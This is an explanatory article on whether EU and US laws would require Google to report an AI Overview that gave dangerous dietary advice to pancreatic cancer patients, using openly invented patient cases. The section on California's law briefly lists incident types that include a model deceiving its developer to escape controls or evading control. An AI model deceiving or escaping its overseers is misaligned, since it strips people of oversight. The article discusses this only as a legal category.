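As of December 2026, hardly any law requires a company to tell a regulator that its search engine gave a dangerous answer. The AI Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food is a good test case. Nobody has published evidence that it injured anyone, so the patients here are invented. Suppose several thousand patients in the European Union read the answer. Marie cuts out fat, loses weight and goes into hospital too weak for chemotherapy. Paul mentions the advice to his dietitian, who corrects it before it harms him. Nobody knows what happens to the others.

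### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires reports only on "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
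- serious harm to property or the environment.

Marie's case probably qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists a condition that requires hospital treatment as an example of serious harm. It also covers indirect causes, such as an AI system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The test is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the AI's error.

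The draft excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use" of a system but covers misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. Google could argue that patients should not take dietary advice from a results page, but people look up their illnesses every day, so this use seems foreseeable.

Paul's case does not qualify because he was not harmed, and neither do the cases of the thousands of readers whose outcomes are unknown. The AI Act's list, unlike the OECD's definition of an incident, does not include harm to communities.

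### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Even Marie's case would not have to be reported under the Act's main reporting rule, which applies only to providers of "high-risk" AI systems (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These are systems used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. General web search is not on the list.

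If a maker intends its search product for diagnosis, the product might count as a medical device. But for such devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

The Act also has a two-day deadline for reporting "widespread infringements", which harm people's collective interests in several EU countries. The Commission's draft gives public health as an example of such an interest. The deadline applies only to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so it may not cover a bad answer even if thousands of people see it.

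In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the rules but not others.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Reporting duty for high-risk systems (Article 73) | August 2, 2026 |
| Classification and safety requirements for high-risk systems with a listed purpose | December 2, 2027 |
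| The same for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Article 73 took effect on time, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk did not. Until December 2027, its reporting duty probably applies to no systems. After that, systems already on the market will mostly stay exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

### The duty for the largest models

Article 55 contains a separate duty, the only one in force that could plausibly cover Marie's case. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for AI. Search is not exempt, because the duty depends on the model rather than its use.

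The details are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to comply with the Act, and Google has signed it. A customised version of Gemini generates AI Overviews, and the code treats versions adapted for different purposes as versions of the same model. Google could still dispute this for a version much smaller than its main models.

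Google would have 15 days to report Marie's case after learning that its model was involved, or 10 days if she had died. The code requires a report when a company suspects a link between its model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood", so Google would not need proof. The first report would cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and Google's response. Google would then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the case being resolved.

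Google would also have to explain the root cause, including the model's output and the inputs that led to it. For a search answer, this should include the retrieved extracts, which outsiders cannot see. The company must keep its records for at least five years. As act legal points out, such evidence is easily lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident.

The main weakness is that the deadline starts only when the company learns of an incident. To keep companies from ignoring incidents, the code requires them to check press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report a case. The Guardian's articles would have alerted Google to the answer about fat, but they identified no injured patient. Unless Marie, her doctor or a journalist connected her weight loss with the AI Overview, Google would have nothing to report.

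The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies must supply data on a near miss only when it seems connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. Paul's case might therefore reach the AI Office as part of the report on Marie, but not by itself. The code does not require companies to publish these reports, so the public might not learn of either case.

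### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. These risks include harm to public health and to users' physical and mental well-being. The search engines must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

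The DSA's list of risks does not mention AI answers, since legislators finished the text shortly before ChatGPT came out. But the risk assessments it requires have to cover the design of the whole service, including its algorithms, so they should include AI Overviews. The 2026 regulation makes this clearer by describing the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the "first point of entry" for judging AI built into a very large search engine.

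Google Search and Bing have been on the list of very large search engines since 2023. ChatGPT joined them on August 31, 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That round did not include Perplexity. The social network X is on the parallel list of very large platforms, so its assessment should cover Grok where the chatbot is part of X.

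ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may not cover answers it gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the product's 159.1 million search users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. They think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled. The DSA might therefore apply to bad advice about fat if ChatGPT finds it on a web page, but not if the model gives the same advice without searching.

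In a DSA risk assessment, Google could describe health misinformation as a general risk and explain its safeguards without mentioning the pancreatic cancer answer. The DSA also sets no deadline for telling the Commission about a particular answer, however many people saw it.

The DSA's rules on data access may be more useful for finding wrong answers. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether AI Overviews take readers from news sites. A medical team could request the number of AI Overviews Google shows for cancer queries and a sample to check. That could supply the total number of answers, which incident databases lack and which is needed to calculate an error rate.

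Under the 2026 regulation, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two EU laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If Google reported Marie's case to the AI Office, the Commission would need Google's agreement to use that report in a DSA case about the same AI Overview.

### American laws on critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of event:

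- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Bad dietary advice is not one of these, so Google would not have to report it in California even if it put 60 patients in hospital.

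New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect only in 2027 and is also aimed at catastrophic harm from the most advanced models.

Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI failures to be reported. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. The bill would not require Google to report Marie's case either.

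These laws address disasters that a single powerful model might cause. A wrong search answer is more likely to harm people one at a time and send them to different hospitals, so their cases may never be recorded as one incident.

### Reporting in medicine and aviation

Drug safety and aviation have much older reporting systems, and both collect cases that the AI laws would miss.

| System | Who files | About what | Near misses |
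|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Manufacturers must report. Doctors and patients can, and in some countries doctors must | Suspected side effects | Usually outside the reports on individual patients |
| Aviation | Crews, airlines and air traffic controllers | Accidents, serious incidents and many lesser problems | Count as serious incidents if an accident was highly probable |
| AI Act, largest models | The model's provider | Serious harm that has happened | Only as background to a serious incident |
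| DSA | The search engine | General risks, once a year | No individual reports |
| California | The model's developer | Catastrophic harm and a few related events | Only if a model's deception raises catastrophic risk |

A doctor who suspects that a medicine caused a rash can report it without proof. Regulators then look for patterns across many reports. A similar system might detect a wrong search answer if several cancer clinics reported malnourished patients who had read the same advice. But each clinic would have to ask its patients what they had read, and nobody currently has a reason to collect the replies.

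Aviation is the better model for Paul's case. In *Identification of serious incidents*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines a serious incident as one with "a high probability of an accident". Investigators want to know what led to the danger and what prevented a worse outcome.

Another ICAO document explains how to avoid treating every small fault as a near-disaster. Investigators identify the most credible accident that could have followed, then consider only the defences that had not already failed. They rate these as effective if several would all have had to fail for the accident to happen, and as limited if few or none remained or only luck prevented it.

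ICAO's test would work well for search answers. A regulator using it would investigate the advice about fat, because it sounded sensible and only a dietitian's question protected Paul. The regulator would ignore the famous advice to eat rocks, because almost every reader would recognise it as absurd, which is a strong defence against harm.

### The case for and against mandatory reporting

The best reason to make reporting compulsory is that the companies hold evidence nobody else has. Google can find out how many people saw an answer, which pages it came from and whether it reappeared after a fix. A reporting duty could have alerted regulators to the answers on cancer diets and liver tests months before the public learned of them. The Commission's draft lists early warning as the first aim of reporting under the AI Act.

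The most obvious objection to requiring a report for every wrong answer is the volume. The estimate based on trending searches suggests that AI Overviews give roughly 5 to 7 million wrong answers an hour. If so, no regulator could read a report on each. In its draft, the Commission makes a similar point about infringements of fundamental rights, where it wants a filter to keep out reports that require no action.

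But most wrong answers are about things like a museum's opening date. If one wrong answer in a million were dangerous (an invented figure), there would be about 40,000 to 60,000 dangerous answers a year worldwide. Drug regulators handle far more reports than that. Companies could also group similar cases, as the EU's code already allows. Finding the dangerous answers would be harder, because Google would have to check health answers systematically instead of waiting for complaints.

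Causation is a more serious problem, because Marie's doctors might never know whether the AI Overview or the cancer made her lose weight, and Google cannot see what she ate. A duty to report only the harms it knows about also gives a company a reason not to investigate.

Industry has also widely criticised the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). A company unsure what to report might flood the regulator with trivial cases or withdraw useful health answers. It might also fear that a victim's lawyer would use its report in court. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

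A duty to report the answer itself would avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Once Google had confirmed that an AI Overview gave dangerous medical advice, it would report the text, how often people saw it, the cause and the correction, without having to find Marie. Google's clinicians already reviewed the Guardian's examples, so the company already does much of the necessary work. People would still dispute what counts as dangerous, especially for answers like the liver ranges.

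### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a standard list of 29 items for describing an AI incident, such as what happened, who was harmed and what the system was doing. Anyone who uses the framework must fill in seven of the items, but the framework does not oblige anyone to file a report. It lets different countries and databases record the same event in the same way, and the Commission wants EU reporting to match it where possible.

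For search answers, governments could require reports of serious harm and ask companies to report hazards voluntarily on the OECD's form, so that Paul's case could be recorded. A company could also write one description for several regulators, which would partly address the complaint about paperwork.

A voluntary form does not give companies a reason to report their errors. They have contributed very little to the existing public databases, and a better form is unlikely to change that if reporting brings only bad publicity. Regulators could offer incentives, such as lower penalties for errors that a company reports promptly. The framework would also need a field for how many people saw an answer, because one AI Overview can mislead thousands of patients before anyone notices.
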